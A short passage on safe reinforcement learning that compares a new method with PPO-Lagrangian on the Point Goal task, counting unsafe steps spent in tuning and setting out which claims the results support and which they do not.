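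On a physical robot, the team would probably stop each tuning run when it reached the target return, which would favour the new method further. If every setting stopped there and had the same cost rate as the final run, tuning would involve 2 million unsafe steps for the new method and 3.75 million for PPO-Lagrangian. The team could claim that its method reaches a return of 15 on Point Goal in a third of the steps and with about half the unsafe steps. It could not claim that the method is safer in general, or extend the result to other tasks and budgets without checking them. If the new method had started from demonstrations, the team would also have to give PPO-Lagrangian the same demonstrations before crediting the algorithm with the saving.
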